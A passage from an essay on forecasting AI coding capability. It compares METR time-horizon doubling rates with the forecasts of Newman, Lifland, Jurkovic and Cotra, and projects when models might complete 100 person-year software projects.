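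Outside the AI companies, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code from real businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 did best and resolved 38.8%. That percentage is very uncertain because there were only ten tasks, but they required agents to follow a company's own rules and habits, which few benchmarks do.

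### Counting the doublings

Newman assumed that AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of about two hours when he wrote, so the number of doublings still needed was

$$\log_2\frac{200{,}000}{2} \approx 16.6$$

which he gave as about 16. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, they would end around the beginning of 2035. Newman added a few more years for models to get from 50% success to full competence. With a doubling every four months, he reached the early 2030s.

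Progress over the following year was faster than either rate. Two hours would have grown to about seven at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. METR's November update put the best models at around 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks. From 40 hours, 12.3 doublings remain. At 3.6 months each, they would take 44 months, until mid-2030.

On the same trend line, models reach one person-year, the size of Writely, in the summer of 2028. They reach 100 person-years, the size of Scalyr, only two years later, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. Much of the disagreement between Newman and his critics is about this second step. Newman thinks models will need skills they don't learn from smaller projects, while his critics think they will mostly need to apply the same skills for longer.

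The 2030 date also depends on accepting a 50% chance of success. If 80% horizons remain four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, models would reach 80% reliability on such projects in early 2031. With a *β* of 0.86, as in earlier examples, they would reach 99% in late 2032, though METR's data provide very little evidence about reliability that high.

The table shows how the 50% date changes under other assumptions. The last row uses the three-hour horizon from OpenAI's research tasks, which happens to bring the count back to about 16 doublings.

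| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | Models reach 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 44 | mid-2030 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 26 | early 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | 80 | mid-2033 |
| Every doubling takes seven months | 86 | early 2034 |
| 3.6 months, starting from three hours | 58 | autumn 2031 |

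Nobody will be able to check these dates the way METR checks shorter horizons, because paying people $120 an hour to do a single 100-person-year task would cost $24 million.

### What could slow the trend

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with doubling times returning to about seven months. It attributes the rapid growth since 2024 to companies greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of the cost of training. They can't keep multiplying it once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The 3.6-month figure suggests that the slowdown had not happened by November, although a recent one would be hard to see.

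Computing power may also become a limit. According to *METR Time Horizons*, spending on chips would reach trillions of dollars after 2030 if it kept growing. In the projection with a constant 3.6-month doubling time, the last doublings come just as companies would reach that level of spending. The trend could slow sooner if growth in inference spending explains much of the recent progress, as Ord has argued, but Redwood Research's reply gives good reasons to doubt that.

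Commenters on the essay also noticed that in METR's chart of 80% horizons, growth seemed to have returned to its older, slower pace after OpenAI's o3, while the 50% horizons kept rising quickly. One commenter cited a METR researcher who thought that noise had raised some recent 50% estimates. The Redwood analysis found no such lag, since its 80% horizons doubled about every three months. If the commenters are right, an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours that doubled every seven months would reach 100 person-years in about 2035, Newman's original date.

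### The case for faster growth

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Each gave a slowdown only 10%. They expected easier doublings partly because horizons had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer period, though they had few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether this would hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

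In their model of faster growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of *d* months, *n* doublings take

$$10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

months. However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 10*d*. If the next doubling took 3.6 months, horizons would become infinite within three years, by late 2029. An infinite horizon makes sense only if a model that can handle long enough tasks can handle all of them, which is exactly what Newman denies.

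Progress since the forecast fits its constant-doubling and accelerating versions about equally well. Both started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. By November 2026, the horizon would have reached about five and a half hours in the constant version and about 12 hours in the accelerating one. The estimate for today's best models is between these, at 7 to 10 hours.

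Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much more about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's scale. At 80% reliability, Jurkovic's median was six weeks and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold difference in the required horizon changes the date by only a year, so the trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold in spring 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2030.

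They also recognised that a long horizon on tidy tasks would not be enough. In a separate forecast, they and forecasters from FutureSearch listed further abilities a coder would need and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each would take. For the ability to change more than 20,000 lines in a program of up to 500,000, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated three months and the FutureSearch forecasters 11. For working from a vague description without tests, Lifland estimated six months, Jurkovic three and the FutureSearch forecasters 18. Coordinating several projects that depend on each other would take only one or two more months.

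The results from SlopCodeBench and Epoch suggest that vague descriptions and missing tests belonged on the list, and the forecasters' 18 months may be closer to the truth than Jurkovic's three. In May 2025, Lifland revised both of his models in response to feedback. The median moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time-horizon model and from 2028 to 2030 in the model with the extra abilities.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

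Cotra based her January forecast of 24 hours on the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a little in case progress had sped up. By March, METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

Cotra then guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. She thought they had already passed 100 hours on some extremely well-specified projects, such as building a compiler. METR's latest figure is around 40 hours, so her new guess looks too high. However, METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, and its update may not cover the newest models.

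Both forecasts were closer than they look when measured in doublings. The January figure was less than one doubling too low, and 100 hours is about 1.3 doublings above 40 hours. At the current pace, models would reach 100 hours in April 2027, about four months later than Cotra guessed in March.
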